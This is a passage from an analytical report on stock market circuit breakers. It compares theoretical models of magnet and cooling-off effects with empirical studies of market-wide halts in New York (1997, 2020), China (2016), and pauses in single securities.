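A circuit breaker's effect on the run depends on how tight its limit is and how much investors expect to lose in a shock. A very wide limit never stops trading, so the run goes ahead. With an intermediate limit and a large expected loss, many investors try to sell early, and their selling triggers the halt. The halt makes them wait until they know whether they need the cash, and then only those who need it sell. This is the best outcome in the model, and the investors could not have reached it on their own.

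The same rule can backfire when the expected loss is small and the limit is tight. Few investors want to sell early, so their sales do not trigger a halt. If the shock then comes, everyone who needs cash sells together and triggers one. Investors foresee this, so some who would have waited without a circuit breaker sell early. If the limit is very tight and the expected loss is large, trading stops both early and late, and people who need cash cannot get it.

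A regulator would therefore want to block sales made out of nervousness and allow the necessary ones. *Circuit breakers and market runs*, a later article of the same title in the *Review of Finance*, confirms that closing the early market would be ideal when no shock has hit, but adds that a planner may be unable to tell which early sales are pre-emptive. Both kinds of sale push the price down, and an ordinary circuit breaker measures only the price.

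### Two investors who disagree

Subrahmanyam takes his traders' need to trade as given. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (*Journal of Finance*, 2024), Chen, Petukhov and colleagues let investors choose how much to hold, and obtain a magnet effect without assuming panic or a deadline. In an earlier version (July 2017), Chen, Petukhov and Wang work through the model for a single trading day.

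One share stands for the whole stock market. It pays a dividend at the end of the day, and everybody sees an estimate of that dividend, which moves at random, typically by about 3% over a day. Optimistic investors, who are right about how fast the dividend will grow, own 90% of the wealth. Pessimistic investors own the rest and value the share 2% lower. The two groups know they disagree, and neither learns from the other or from the price. The optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy more shares, and the pessimists sell short, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less. If the price falls 5% from its opening level, the stock market closes for the rest of the day.

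Without the circuit breaker, the price is an average of the two valuations, weighted by wealth:

1 ÷ price = (optimists' share of wealth ÷ their valuation) + (pessimists' share ÷ their valuation).

If the optimists value the share at $100 and the pessimists at $98, the price is 1 ÷ (0.9/100 + 0.1/98), or about $99.80. The pessimists have little influence on the price because they have little money.

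#### Why borrowing has to end before the halt

Suppose an optimist with $100 borrows another $100 and holds $200 of shares. If the price halves, the optimist loses the entire $100. While the market is open, the optimist can manage this risk by selling some shares whenever the price drops, which keeps the debt in proportion. After the market closes, the optimist can only wait for the dividend, which in the model could be almost nothing.

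The investors in the model judge an outcome by the logarithm of their final wealth. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so no expected profit can make up for even a tiny chance of losing everything. The optimists therefore repay all their debts before the market closes. The pessimists likewise buy back the shares they sold short, because the price could rise without limit while the market is closed.

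Every loan needs a borrower, so once nobody borrows, nobody can lend, and all the wealth in the model has to be in shares. The optimists want more shares but can spend only their own money, so the pessimists have to hold the rest. The pessimists will put all their wealth into shares only at a price that seems fair by their own lower estimate, so the price in the example at the moment of closing is $98 instead of $99.80.

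The halt forces everyone else to stop borrowing, so the pessimists set this price even when they own too little to have much influence on normal trading. The drop is larger when they own less, because the ordinary price is then closer to $100.

#### What happens as the price nears the limit

The optimists know this in advance, so they start selling before the price reaches the limit. Chen and colleagues call this "self-predatory" trading because it drives down the price of shares the optimists own. The price has to fall until they no longer want to sell.

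As a result, a circuit breaker lowers the price for any given estimate of the dividend. The effect is negligible when the price is far from the limit and grows as the price nears it. It reaches as much as 1.2% a quarter of the way through the day, but at most 0.3% three-quarters of the way through, because less time is left for the pessimists' forecast to matter.

When bad news widens the gap between the price and the estimated dividend, the price falls by a larger percentage than the dividend. If the estimated dividend falls 3% while the ratio of price to dividend falls from 1 to 0.985, the price falls to 0.97 × 0.985 of its old level, a drop of about 4.5%. In the 2017 calculation, volatility without a circuit breaker never exceeds about 3.2% a day. With a circuit breaker, volatility reaches 6% if the price is at the limit a quarter of the way through the day, and 4.5% if it is there three-quarters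 of the way through.

Chen and colleagues define the magnet effect as the extra probability, caused by the circuit breaker itself, that the price reaches the limit within a short time such as 10 or 30 minutes. A standard formula for random movements gives a feel for its size. If the price moves at random with daily volatility σ and no trend, the chance that it falls by a distance *d* within a fraction *h* of the day is

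2 × Φ(−*d* ÷ (σ√*h*)),

where Φ gives the probability that a normally distributed quantity comes out below a given number of standard deviations. Thirty minutes is 1/13 of an American trading day. With the price 1% above the limit and volatility at 3.2%, the chance of a halt in the next half hour is about 26%. If the circuit breaker raises volatility over that last stretch to an average of 5%, the chance is about 47%.

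When the price is only 0.1% above the limit, the two chances are 91% and 94%. The effect is therefore strongest at intermediate distances from the limit. It is weak far from the limit because the circuit breaker hardly changes volatility there, and weak just above it because a halt is nearly certain anyway.

Data from before a circuit breaker existed can mislead anyone who uses it to set a limit, because the limit itself changes how people trade. If prices used to fall 5% once every few years, a 5% limit will probably stop trading more often than that. Chen and colleagues warn that regulators who overlook this may pick a limit that is much too tight.

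#### Where the model is kinder to halts

Even in this model, the circuit breaker has some benefits. When the pessimists' views change with the news, it makes daily price swings of more than 6% less common, though swings between 4.5% and 6% become more common. Fewer extreme swings can mean fewer margin calls and forced sales. Closing the market also protects investors with mistaken beliefs, who lose money on average while they can trade.

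The 2017 drafts emphasize the harm to investors who trade to share risk. The later version is more balanced. According to its 2023 abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023), a circuit breaker can make investors better or worse off overall, depending on how much of their trading is meant to share risk and how much is irrational speculation.

The fall in price also depends on the optimists needing to borrow. If the economy contains enough safe bonds, and the optimists are rich enough to own every share without borrowing, they set the closing price themselves. The circuit breaker can then raise the price and reduce volatility. Chen and colleagues doubt that this describes the United States, where they estimated that the supply of safe bonds in 2016 was worth less than the stock market, even on a generous count. They still calculate higher volatility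 over a wide range of cases below that level.

The length of the halt raises a more serious doubt. The modelled market closes for the rest of the day, while the first two American halts can end after 15 minutes. At 3% daily volatility, a typical move over 15 minutes is about 0.6%. Real investors with moderate debt could survive that without repaying all of it. When Chen and colleagues put a floor under the dividend, their optimists can keep some debt through the closure and, if rich enough as a group, again set the price. The size of the effect in the main version is therefore a poor guide to a short halt, though borrowers close to their limits would still have reason to cut back.

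The model also leaves out everything that Greenwald and Stein counted in favour of halts. In the model, news is public, nobody is unsure what price an order will get, and investors learn nothing while the market is closed. Chen and colleagues defend this choice in their March 2017 draft, arguing that earlier economists nearly assumed the need for a halt by starting with a market that was already failing. But a halt has very little to fix in a market with no failures. They accept in the July version that a full account of the benefits would have to include such imperfections. They add that missing information is probably a smaller problem for the whole stock market than for a single share, which would make Greenwald and Stein's argument a better case for single-share pauses than for market-wide halts.

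### What decides whether a halt speeds or slows the selling

The example of the fund with shares at $94 shows how the two sides fit together. The fund's decision depends on what it would get for its shares if the price reached $93, and both the deadline and the information gained in the halt change that amount. Suppose the halt attracts buyers who had held back, and their orders raise the average reopening price by $1.

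| Situation | Value per share if the price reaches $93 | Fund sells early if the chance of that exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| No halt rule | $92.80 | 50% |
| Halt, with a deadline and no new buyers | $91.60 | 25% |
| Halt, no deadline | $92.50 | 40% |
| Halt, with a deadline and new buyers | $92.60 | 43% |
| Halt, no deadline and new buyers | $93.50 | Never |

Removing the deadline and bringing in the new buyers each help, but with only one of these changes, the fund still sells sooner than it would in a market without a halt rule. With both, being caught in the halt is worth more than the $93.40 the fund would get by selling now, so it always waits. The magnet effect becomes a cooling-off effect, in which the prospect of a halt makes sellers more patient.

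The numbers are invented, but the comparison holds generally. A halt rule speeds up selling if traders expect to do worse inside the halt than by trading through the fall, and slows it if they expect to do better. Deadlines, debts and margin calls make faster selling more likely, while information that brings in buyers makes slower selling more likely.

Knowing the limit matters because the fund has to judge how likely a halt is. If the limit is published as $93, the fund knows at $94 that a halt is close. If it knew only that a halt might come somewhere between $80 and $93, a halt would seem less likely at $94, and its apparent likelihood would rise more gradually as the price fell. But secrecy could leave large investors counting on a quick exit, which the Brady task force wanted to prevent by having them know about halts in advance.

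The models disagree most about how tight a limit should be. In Draus and Van Achter's model, a fairly tight limit can stop a run because the people trying to sell don't need to sell. In *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Vereckey's interview for MIT, Hui Chen says a tight limit is likely to backfire because it repeatedly interrupts people who have good reasons to trade. He wants the limit set in proportion to the market's normal volatility, so it would be wider in a country such as China than in the United States. Both positions can be right, because Draus and Van Achter assume that people sell mostly out of nervousness, while Chen assumes they are mostly responding to news. Chen also doubts that price alone should trigger a halt, and wants regulators to look for more direct evidence of disorderly trading.

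Theory cannot determine how many real sellers are nervous, and studies of actual markets disagree. *An empirical behavioural order-driven model with price limit rules* (Gu, Xiong and colleagues, 2017) lists some studies that find a magnet effect near price limits, others that find cooling-off, and one that finds a magnet effect near the limit above the price and cooling-off near the limit below it.

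The models give little weight to the systems that process and clear trades. Kodres considers allowing these systems time to work one of the better reasons to keep circuit breakers, even if halts do not calm prices. A halt provides time to check who is solvent, which the Brady task force also valued. It also lets clearing houses collect extra margin and slow systems catch up with the orders they have received. Kodres argues that if traders begin to suspect that their orders are not going through properly, mistrust adds to the panic and becomes a bigger problem than the falling prices.

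## What happened when whole markets were halted

American exchanges have halted the whole stock market on five days since 1988, and China's did so on two days in January 2016. In China, the index reached a second limit within minutes of reopening. That limit closed the market for the day, and the regulator suspended the rule after four trading days. In March 2020, the American market reopened four times and never reached its second limit. The evidence for a magnet effect is strongest for limits that close the market for the day and is divided for short halts. Nobody has shown how far prices would have fallen on any of these days without a halt.

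### The missing comparison

The effect of a halt is hard to measure because no one can observe the same day both with and without it. The simplest substitute is to compare the minutes after a halt with the minutes before. But a halt comes, by design, at one of the worst moments of the day, and violent markets tend to calm down somewhat anyway, so calmer trading after a halt doesn't by itself show that the halt helped.

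A study that looks only at days with a halt can find a magnet effect where none exists. Suppose a price moves up or down one point each minute on the toss of a coin, and trading halts if it falls two points below its starting level within four minutes. Six of the sixteen possible sequences lead to a halt. In five of those six the first move is down, and in all six the last two moves before the halt are down. The price would seem drawn to the limit on those days, although it moved at random. A fair test also has to include the times when the price came close to the limit and turned back.

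Researchers can also compare periods with and without a halt rule, but exchanges usually introduce such rules after trouble, so the periods tend to differ in other ways. For single-security pauses, researchers can compare halted shares with shares that kept trading. They can't do this for a market-wide halt because no shares in the country are still trading.

The number of events is also tiny. Four of the five days on which American markets were halted fell within a week and a half and had the same cause. Even millions of trades from one afternoon are not independent evidence about halts. South Korea's exchange had stopped trading nine times in 2026 by mid-October, which may eventually give researchers more events to study.

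*Stock Market Crashes and the Performance of Circuit Breakers* (Lauterbach and Ben-Zion, 1993) provides early, mildly favourable evidence from the Tel Aviv exchange during the crash of October 1987. Halts there reduced the initial loss and the imbalance of orders at the next day's opening, but had no effect on how prices responded in the long run.

### New York, 27 October 1997

Falling Asian markets had already unsettled American investors when trading opened on Monday 27 October 1997. At 2:36 p.m. the Dow was down 350 points, and trading in shares, options and index futures stopped until 3:06. By 3:30 the Dow had lost another 200 points, which triggered a second halt and ended the trading day thirty minutes early. These times come from the SEC's *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* (1998), for which SEC staff reviewed trading records and interviewed traders at twelve brokers and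 three fund companies.

The staff concluded that the first halt was unnecessary. A 350-point fall was only 4.54%, and the Dow had fallen by at least that percentage on 11 earlier days since 1945. No firm reported panic selling or a shortage of cash. A few firms used the half hour to check their orders, and most just waited. Reopening went smoothly, and over 82% of the S&P 500 shares on the NYSE were trading again by 3:10.

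It is less clear whether the limits drew prices towards them, and the SEC staff called the evidence on the first limit mixed. The S&P 500 shares fell by 0.01% a minute until about one o'clock, 0.03% a minute from then until the first halt, and 0.10% a minute between the two halts, which looks like acceleration towards a limit. However, the Dow came within seven points of the first limit at 1:59 and then recovered about 70 points, and trading volume did not surge before the halt.

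The case is stronger for the second limit, which nearly all the firms said had pulled the market down. The cost of trading also rose. The average effective spread, which is twice the distance between a trade's price and the midpoint of the best bid and offer, went from 12.9 cents a share before the first halt to 18.1 cents after it. Traders who had to adjust their positions before the close seem to have moved their selling to the futures market, where orders went through faster. Futures prices dropped, and share traders took this as a sign that the market was about to shut.

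Even here the pattern is mixed. The steepest one-minute falls came around 3:12 to 3:14 and 3:24 to 3:25, and the decline eased just before 3:30. The firms also could not separate the effect of the limit from the effect of losing the rest of the day, so they did not know whether the Dow would have fallen as far if the second halt had left time for a normal close.

One group of sellers, firms that traded on quantitative models, told the SEC that they had sold no faster as the limits approached. Their models did not account for halts, and the firms could not rewrite them in an afternoon. AI agents are less predictable in this respect because an agent that learns of a limit can change its plan within minutes.

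#### What happened in the order books

Goldstein and Kavajecz (2000), in *Liquidity Provision during Circuit Breakers and Extreme Market Movements*, reconstructed the order books of 100 companies on the NYSE, mostly at half-hour intervals, and compared them with order books from two ordinary periods earlier that year.

They tested for a magnet effect by comparing three half-hours. The Dow was well away from the limit in the first, came within six points of it and turned back in the second, and reached it in the third. Including the second meant they were not studying only the approach that ended in a halt. Traders placed more market orders to sell near the limit, but similar bursts had occurred in the first half-hour, so a falling market alone could explain them. The cancelled buy orders are harder to explain that way, because traders withdrew unusually large ones in the last nine minutes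 of the second and third half-hours but not in the first.

The half-hour halt attracted hardly any buyers. During it, the waiting buy orders for an average company fell from 109,138 shares to 107,163, and the number of companies with no buy orders rose from 4 to 15. The new buy orders were closer to the last price than the cancelled ones, which left slightly more buy orders just below that price and fewer further down.

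This result counts against Greenwald and Stein's argument that a halt brings buyers back, but it isn't a clean test because the NYSE published advance price indications for only a few shares. Nobody had been through a market-wide halt before, and Goldstein and Kavajecz add that many traders may not have known they could still enter orders.

The order books were thinnest the next day. The average gap between the best waiting buy and sell orders grew from $0.75 on Monday to $2.90 on Tuesday, because many orders had expired at Monday's close and traders did not replace them. The exchange's specialists, with some help from floor brokers, made up for the missing orders and kept the quoted gap at about 25 cents. The Dow fell another 188 points by 10:06 on Tuesday but finished the day up 337. Goldstein and Kavajecz think the shortage of waiting sell orders helps explain why the Dow rose so fast.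 They could not tell whether traders had stayed away because of Monday's fall or because they feared another halt.

The NYSE supplied the data for this study, and Goldstein began it as a visiting scholar there. The exchange was also a leading member of the Wharton research centre that published the paper. The favourable findings about the specialists suited the NYSE, but the finding that its circuit breaker had no detectable benefit for liquidity did not.

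Closing early also caused losses. One firm told the SEC that it lost over $1 million on an option position it could not close, and the staff thought such losses could have been many times larger on a day when many options expired. The next day, Hong Kong's market fell 14% and Tokyo's fell 4%. Some traders blamed the early close, but foreign markets had also fallen sharply after earlier American declines without a halt.

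The closest comparison is 13 October 1989, when the Dow fell 6.91% without a market-wide halt. The SEC staff considered that decline similar to the one with halts. So a fall of about 7% could happen with or without halts, which is evidence against any claim that they greatly reduced or worsened the decline.

### China, January 2016

China's regulator introduced its circuit breaker after the CSI 300, an index covering about 70% of the Chinese stock market by value, lost 45% between June and August 2015. Under the new rule, a 5% move in either direction from the previous close halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move ended trading for the day.

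The rule first halted the market on Monday 4 January 2016, the day it took effect. Trading stopped at 1:12 p.m., when the index was down 5%, and resumed at 1:27. The index was down 7% at 1:33. On Thursday 7 January the first halt came at 9:42, 12 minutes after the opening, and the second came at 9:58, about a minute after the market reopened. Investors could trade for about 13 minutes that day. The regulator suspended the rule from the next morning.

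#### Days with the rule and days without it

*Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, by Jian, Zhu and colleagues, compares the four days under the rule with the ten trading days before it. They counted sudden jumps in second-by-second prices of CSI 300 futures, defined as price changes too large to be part of the ordinary movement around them.

| CSI 300 futures | Ten days without the rule | Four days with the rule |
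|---|---|---|
| Minutes studied | 2,700 | 624 |
| Jumps found | 13 | 10 |
| Minutes with a jump | 0.48% | 1.60% |
| Average size of a jump | 0.08% | 0.21% |
| Contracts traded per minute | 52 | 81 |

Jumps were more than three times as frequent under the rule and more than twice as large. This comparison alone proves little, because late December had been calm. Jian and colleagues treat the rule as the main difference between the two periods, arguing that no major economic news arrived in those four days. That is a strong assumption for a week in which the market fell 7% twice.

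In a second and better test, they checked whether jumps became more likely as the index approached the 5% limit. Each percentage point closer to the limit raised the chance of a jump in a given minute by about 1.2 percentage points, which is large compared with the average chance of 1.6%. They then looked at an earlier period, before the rule existed, when the index fell far enough that the rule would have stopped trading. In that period, closeness to where the limit would have been made no significant difference to jumps. If falling prices alone made jumps more likely, the same pattern should have appeared in both periods.

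But the estimate depends on ten jumps in four days, and it is statistically significant for only two of the three Chinese index futures. The two usual signs of a magnet effect did not appear either. Ordinary volatility did not rise significantly near the limit, and even within the last percentage point before the limit, the futures price fell in the next minute only about half the time.

Traders rushing to trade seem to have mattered more than a shortage of buyers. Trading increased as the market neared the limit, while the number of orders waiting at the best prices hardly changed. In New York in 1997, by contrast, buyers withdrew some of their orders as the market neared the limit. A Chinese state research foundation partly funded the work by Jian and colleagues, one of whom works at the Shenzhen Stock Exchange's research institute.

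#### What other Chinese data add

Studies of individual shares are less favourable to circuit breakers. *Magnet effects of circuit breakers in electronic order‐driven markets* (Xiang and Lu, 2023) used more than 30 million observations of trades and found that share prices tended to fall further as the market neared its limits. The effect was larger for the 7% limit than for the 5% one, which may partly explain the disagreement with Jian and colleagues, who left out everything after the first halt. Risky shares, thinly traded shares and shares that attracted a lot of attention were the most affected. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (Wong, Kong and Li) also reports a magnet effect, both in the index and in individual shares.

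Kim, Suardi and Zhao, in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, conclude that the halts delayed price adjustments and contributed to volatility and speculation. Hu and Ming (2025), in *When Do Circuit Breakers Stabilize Markets?*, also estimate that the halts raised volatility significantly. They built a model in which a circuit breaker dampens mild shocks and amplifies severe ones. If the model is right, it weakens the case for circuit breakers, because exchanges keep them for severe shocks.

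These studies all cover the same two days, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Based on them, the Chinese rule probably made matters worse in the minutes before a halt. We can't tell from them how much of the week's loss of more than 10% the rule caused, because investors may have wanted to sell anyway.

### New York, March 2020

The American rule stopped trading four times between 9 and 18 March 2020, as the coronavirus spread. Each halt came after the S&P 500 had fallen 7%, and trading resumed without a second halt that day.

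On 9 March the halt came later than it should have. The S&P 500 index uses the last closing price for any share that has not yet traded that day, and many NYSE shares open slowly because their auctions are partly manual. Connault found that a fund tracking the index was already down 7% at about 9:10, before the market opened. The index was down only 3.6% when trading began at 9:30, and its fall did not reach 7% until 9:34:13. With current prices for every share, the halt would have begun one second after the opening. A trigger based on the combined activity of AI agents could lag in the same way if some agents reported their activity late.

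The delay also affects what we can learn from these days about a magnet effect. Traders who watched the fund had more than twenty minutes' notice on 9 March, and index futures had hit their overnight limit on three of the four mornings. A last-minute rush is less likely when many people know well in advance that a halt is coming.

#### Two studies and their different yardsticks

The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' own industry group, judged the halts a success in *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, which reports on a study of companies near the bottom of the S&P 500 and others just too small to be in it. On average, returns steadied after trading resumed, selling pressure eased, and prices became more informative. Just before the halts, traders tended to trade less aggressively, the opposite of a magnet effect.

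The finding about the minutes before the halts is useful evidence, though traders may have held back because they had so much warning. The finding about the minutes afterwards is weaker, because it compares them with the worst minutes of the morning. The study's comparison group, the companies outside the index, fared no differently from the companies inside it. This shows that belonging to the index made little difference, but it can't show how the market would have behaved without a halt, because the halts stopped trading in both groups.

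The Federation represents the organisations that run circuit breakers, so it had an interest in the answer. But it also reported an unfavourable finding, that traders who normally supply liquidity were more reluctant to do so after a market-wide halt than after a pause in a single share.

*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reaches a more mixed result using difference-in-differences. This method takes the change in a group affected by an event and subtracts the change over the same period in a group that was not affected. If spreads widen by 8 cents in the first group and by 5 cents in the second, the estimated effect of the event is 3 cents. An unaffected group is hard to find here because every American share stopped trading at once, so the comparison has to come from another time or place.

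By this measure the halts made trading conditions worse immediately after the market reopened, when volatility rose and spreads widened. But people also traded more, and in particular they bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest. Greenwald and Stein would have hoped for this, but Goldstein and Kavajecz failed to find it in 1997. The study concludes that the halts still helped to stabilise the market.

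The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because they use different baselines. Suppose the spread on a share is 20 cents just before a halt and 12 cents just after, but would have dropped to 8 cents without one. The spread after the halt is 8 cents narrower than it was before, but 4 cents wider than it would have been if trading had continued. The second comparison is the right one for judging a halt, provided the comparison group is a good one.

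#### The rest of the day

Prices did not bounce back after the halts. On three of the four days, according to the NYSE's own account, which Kodres quotes, the market stayed near the 7% level for most of the rest of the day. On the fourth, 16 March, it held there until noon and later fell almost twice as far. Kodres takes this as a sign that the halts slowed the fall but did not stop it.

Kodres also thinks the magnet effect was at work, because prices seemed to fall faster as they neared the limit. This is weak evidence, since even a price that moves at random will seem to speed up if we look only at days when it reaches a limit. Chen and colleagues report more formal support. In their data, volatility rose and trading grew heavier near a limit, as their model predicts. So the evidence on what traders did before the American halts remains contradictory.

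In an interview with MIT Sloan, Hui Chen asked whether it had been necessary to pause the market so often during "a major fundamental shock". People were unlikely to change their views of the pandemic much in 15 minutes. But the halts left the market in working order. Connault found that trading stopped and restarted smoothly on 9 March, and that some traders' software could handle the halt without help.

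### Why China had second halts and the United States did not

The most obvious difference between China in 2016 and the United States in 2020 is how far apart the two limits were. The American rule of 1997 was more like China's rule than the American rule that replaced it.

| Halt day | First limit | Second limit | Gap in percentage points | Time from reopening to second halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
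| US, 27 October 1997 | 4.5% | 7.1% | 2.6 | 24 minutes |
| China, 4 January 2016 | 5% | 7% | 2 | 6 minutes |
| China, 7 January 2016 | 5% | 7% | 2 | About 1 minute |
| US, four days in March 2020 | 7% | 13% | 6 | No second halt |

A narrow gap between the limits would produce second halts even if traders ignored the limits. Under the Chinese rule, the futures price typically moved by about 0.18% a minute. If the minutes were independent, the typical move over a four-hour trading day would be about 2.8%. The formula for random movements used earlier for the magnet effect then gives a chance of about 45% that the market would fall another 2 points after reopening on 7 January. With a 6-point gap, the chance of a second halt would have been about 2%.

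The gap explains why second halts were likely, but not why they came so fast. If the price moved at random at that rate, the chance of it falling another 2 points within a minute of reopening would be less than 1%, even allowing for news that arrived during the 15-minute halt. Sellers must have built up while the market was closed, or rushed when it reopened, or both. The market was then only 2 points away from closing for the day, so anyone who needed to sell had a strong reason to do so before others did.

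The American record is not strong evidence that halts calm traders either. Even if shares were moving by 5% a day, the chance of a second halt on a morning like 9 March was only about one in five, so four such days without one are unremarkable. The wider gap between the American limits is enough to explain them, whether or not the first halt calmed anybody. Staged limits on a population of AI agents would raise the same problem, since a second limit set just above the first will often be triggered by chance.

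The first limit was also closer to normal movements in China. A 5% fall was about four times a typical day's movement in late December 2015, but less than twice a typical day's movement the following week. The rule itself may have caused some of the extra volatility. Monash Lens' *Just another bad day in the office for China's lonely stock traders* (2017) also says that 5% was possibly too low for such a volatile market. After 1997, the American authorities decided that their own limit was too low and loosened the rule.

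Investors' experience is the hardest explanation to test. Kim and colleagues point out that individual investors dominate the Chinese market, and these investors had never traded under a circuit breaker before 4 January. New York's traders were just as inexperienced in 1997, when few entered orders during the halt. In March 2020 they added orders throughout the halts, although the rule had not stopped trading for more than 22 years. Most of them are unlikely to have learned this from the 1997 halt. Better information during the halts and software written to account for the rule are more likely reasons.

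## What happened when single securities were halted or limited

Exchanges have paused or limited single securities many thousands of times, so studies of these events have much more data than studies of market-wide halts. Their results still conflict. A large European study finds that trading slows before a pause, while studies of daily price limits in Asia are split on this. Estimates of a pause's effect on later volatility range from a doubling to a cut of almost a third. Two extreme days add evidence on where to stop trading. On 6 May 2010, prices recovered just after a five-second pause in one futures contract. On 24 August 2015, more than a thousand separate pauses made prices less reliable.

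### How researchers test for a magnet effect

If a limit attracts the price, traders should behave differently near it. *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) lists several signs of this. Traders send more orders in the direction of the limit, or cancel orders waiting at a set price and trade immediately instead. Those who normally supply liquidity supply less of it.

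These signs need a comparison, because a falling share attracts hurried selling even without a limit. Suppose a share with a 10% limit takes ten minutes to go from 7% down to 8% down, then six minutes to reach 9%. If similar shares without a limit speed up just as much, the limit has not added to the acceleration. Researchers therefore look for moves of the same size from before the rule existed, or for moments when the price was further from the limit. Sifat and Mohamad warn that these substitutes are less certain than the control group in an experiment.

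A common statistical method is the logit model, which estimates the odds that the next trade will push the price further towards the limit. Its inputs include the last price change, the size of recent trades, the movement of the whole market and the orders waiting in the book.

### Daily price limits in China and Taiwan

Wan, Xie and colleagues (2015), in *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits*, studied all ordinary mainland Chinese shares with a 10% price limit from 2000 to 2011. Shares reached the upper limit 62,346 times and the lower limit 44,216 times, counting each share once a day. The researchers divided the part of each move toward the limit between 5% and 10% into ten equal steps and timed each step. Prices generally slowed as they neared the limit, except for shares rising in a bull market, which kept a steady speed until they were up about 9%.

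The slowdown is evidence of a cooling-off effect, but the later steps of an approach would tend to take longer even without a limit, because they come later in the day and prices move fastest soon after the opening. The same data look more like a magnet effect when measured by trades instead of minutes. Each trade moved the price further than the one before until shortly before the limit, and trades in the direction of the limit grew until the last few.

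Wan, Wang and colleagues (2018) studied the same exchanges and years in *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets*, fitting a separate logit model to each of 85,725 approaches to a limit. For shares heading for the upper limit in a bull market, a 0.1% rise in the price lowered the odds of another upward trade by 22.6% on average. They interpret this as cooling-off. However, small reversals are common in any share, because some trades take place at the lowest offer and others at the highest bid. Reversals that became stronger near the limit would be better evidence of cooling-off, but the study did not find them. Within the last percentage point the figure was again 22.6%, and for falling shares and bear markets it was slightly smaller near the limit than over the whole approach. These results are better evidence against a strong magnet effect than for a cooling-off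 effect.

Other researchers find that upper and lower price limits have different effects. Cho and colleagues found that the prices of 345 shares in Taiwan in 1998 and 1999 accelerated clearly towards the upper limit but only weakly towards the lower one. Two more of the studies that Gu and colleagues review find the same imbalance, and Zhang and Zhu (2014) find a cooling-off effect at the lower limit.

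Fear of being locked in does not explain this imbalance well, since a seller trapped in a falling share has more to fear than a buyer who misses a rising one. Some of the attraction at the upper limit may be deliberate. Sifat and Mohamad describe a 2019 study by Chen, Gao and colleagues in which large Chinese investors pushed shares up towards the limit and sold them the next day. Chinese traders call such investors the "dare-to-die corps". We can learn little from such trading about whether frightened sellers would hurry to sell as a halt approached.

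The evidence that price limits delay price changes is more consistent. In the 2015 data, 64% of shares that reached the upper limit opened higher the next day than they had closed, and 76% of those that reached the lower limit opened lower. The limits had evidently stopped many of these prices before they finished moving.

### Why the studies disagree

Sifat and Mohamad's table lists 33 studies of the magnet effect, of which 21 find one and 12 do not. The count is only a rough guide. The table counts Goldstein and Kavajecz's study of October 1997 as a positive result, though their evidence was mixed. It also lists a 2019 study of Malaysian shares, by Sifat, Mohamad and a third author, as finding a magnet effect, while the survey's text cites the same study for a mild repelling effect.

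Studies using intraday prices have not settled whether the magnet effect exists. Of the 21 such studies, 14 found the effect, compared with 7 of the 12 that used only daily prices. Daily prices are poorly suited to the question because they barely show a rush in the last ten minutes before a limit is reached.

The type of security seems to matter more. Most of the futures studies find no magnet effect, and two find that prices tend to turn back near the limit. A trader who cannot sell one futures contract can often sell a close substitute, so being locked in does less harm. This is like removing the fund's deadline in the earlier example.

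The length of the stop may matter for the same reason. *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* examines 3,271 volatility interruptions, the short auctions that European exchanges use, on two major markets. As prices approached the threshold, trading became less aggressive and less volatile, and falling prices began to recover. A sample made up entirely of interruptions should exaggerate any magnet effect, as the coin-toss example showed, so these results are strong evidence that there was none. Keeping the thresholds secret, which looked useful in theory, made no visible difference to this result when the stop was short.

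### Trading after a pause

Early evidence on trading after halts was unfavourable. *Volume, Volatility, and New York Stock Exchange Trading Halts* (Lee, Ready and Seguin, 1994) compared halts in single shares with "pseudohalts", periods of normal trading at the same time of day, of the same length and with an equally large price move relative to the market. On the first full trading day after a real halt, volume was 230% higher than after a pseudohalt, and volatility was 50% to 115% higher. The extra volatility faded within hours, but the extra volume lasted into the third day.

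However, the exchange chose when to call these halts, often because of news. Two shares can both fall 4% in an hour while only one is waiting for a takeover announcement. That share would probably trade more heavily afterwards even if the exchange did not halt it. Lee and colleagues found that part of the increase depended on how much the media covered the company, which suggests that the matching did not fully account for news.

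Automatic pauses avoid this problem because a fixed rule triggers them. Hautsch and Horvath (2017), in *How Effective are Trading Pauses?*, collected all 1,513 five-minute pauses on Nasdaq between June 2010 and June 2014 and kept the 195 with enough trading before and after to measure. They compared these with 1,755 sharp moves in the same shares between January 2009 and May 2010, before the rule existed. Volatility was higher than in the matched moves during the half hour before a pause, and about twice as high for roughly 30 minutes after it. Spreads were also wider after the pause.

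The pauses also had benefits. Traders began placing orders against the price trend even before trading stopped, and did so more heavily during the pause. The orders in the book soon indicated the price at which trading would settle. Hautsch and Horvath suggest that people are more willing to trade against a violent price move when they know a pause will protect them if the move continues. In the version published in 2019, they still conclude that pauses cause extra volatility and do not cool markets off.

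Part of that extra volatility may come from the choice of comparison group. Until April 2013 a share had to move 10% within five minutes to trigger a pause, but the comparison group includes any move of more than 5%. Trading is probably more volatile around larger moves, with or without a pause.

*Effectiveness of Trading Pauses* (Kasahara and Yamada, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, using about 873,000 daily observations of Tokyo's 500 largest listed companies. The Tokyo exchange sets its limits in yen, which creates something close to an experiment. Suppose the limit is ¥15 for shares below ¥1,000 and ¥30 for shares above. A share at ¥990 then pauses after a move of about 1.5%, while a share at ¥1,010 pauses after about 3%. If both rise 2% on similar news, only the first pauses, for a reason unrelated to the company.

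In a simple comparison, paused shares are more volatile afterward than unpaused ones, because pauses follow bigger news. Kasahara and Yamada use the yen limits to remove this bias and find that a pause reduces volatility in the following half hour by about 31%. They attribute the reduction to new orders that traders placed against the initial move during the pause, at prices good enough to shift the expected opening price. About 14% of the initial move had reversed by the time trading began.

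Some of the 31% effect may reflect timing, since a paused share starts trading a few minutes later, when the market is usually calmer. But Kasahara and Yamada still find an effect of roughly 10% when they start measuring 90 minutes later, which a delay of a few minutes can hardly explain. The larger limitation is that nearly all these pauses happened at the morning opening, after relatively small price moves. The benefit was also weaker for volatile shares that had recently fallen, especially when the whole market was falling.

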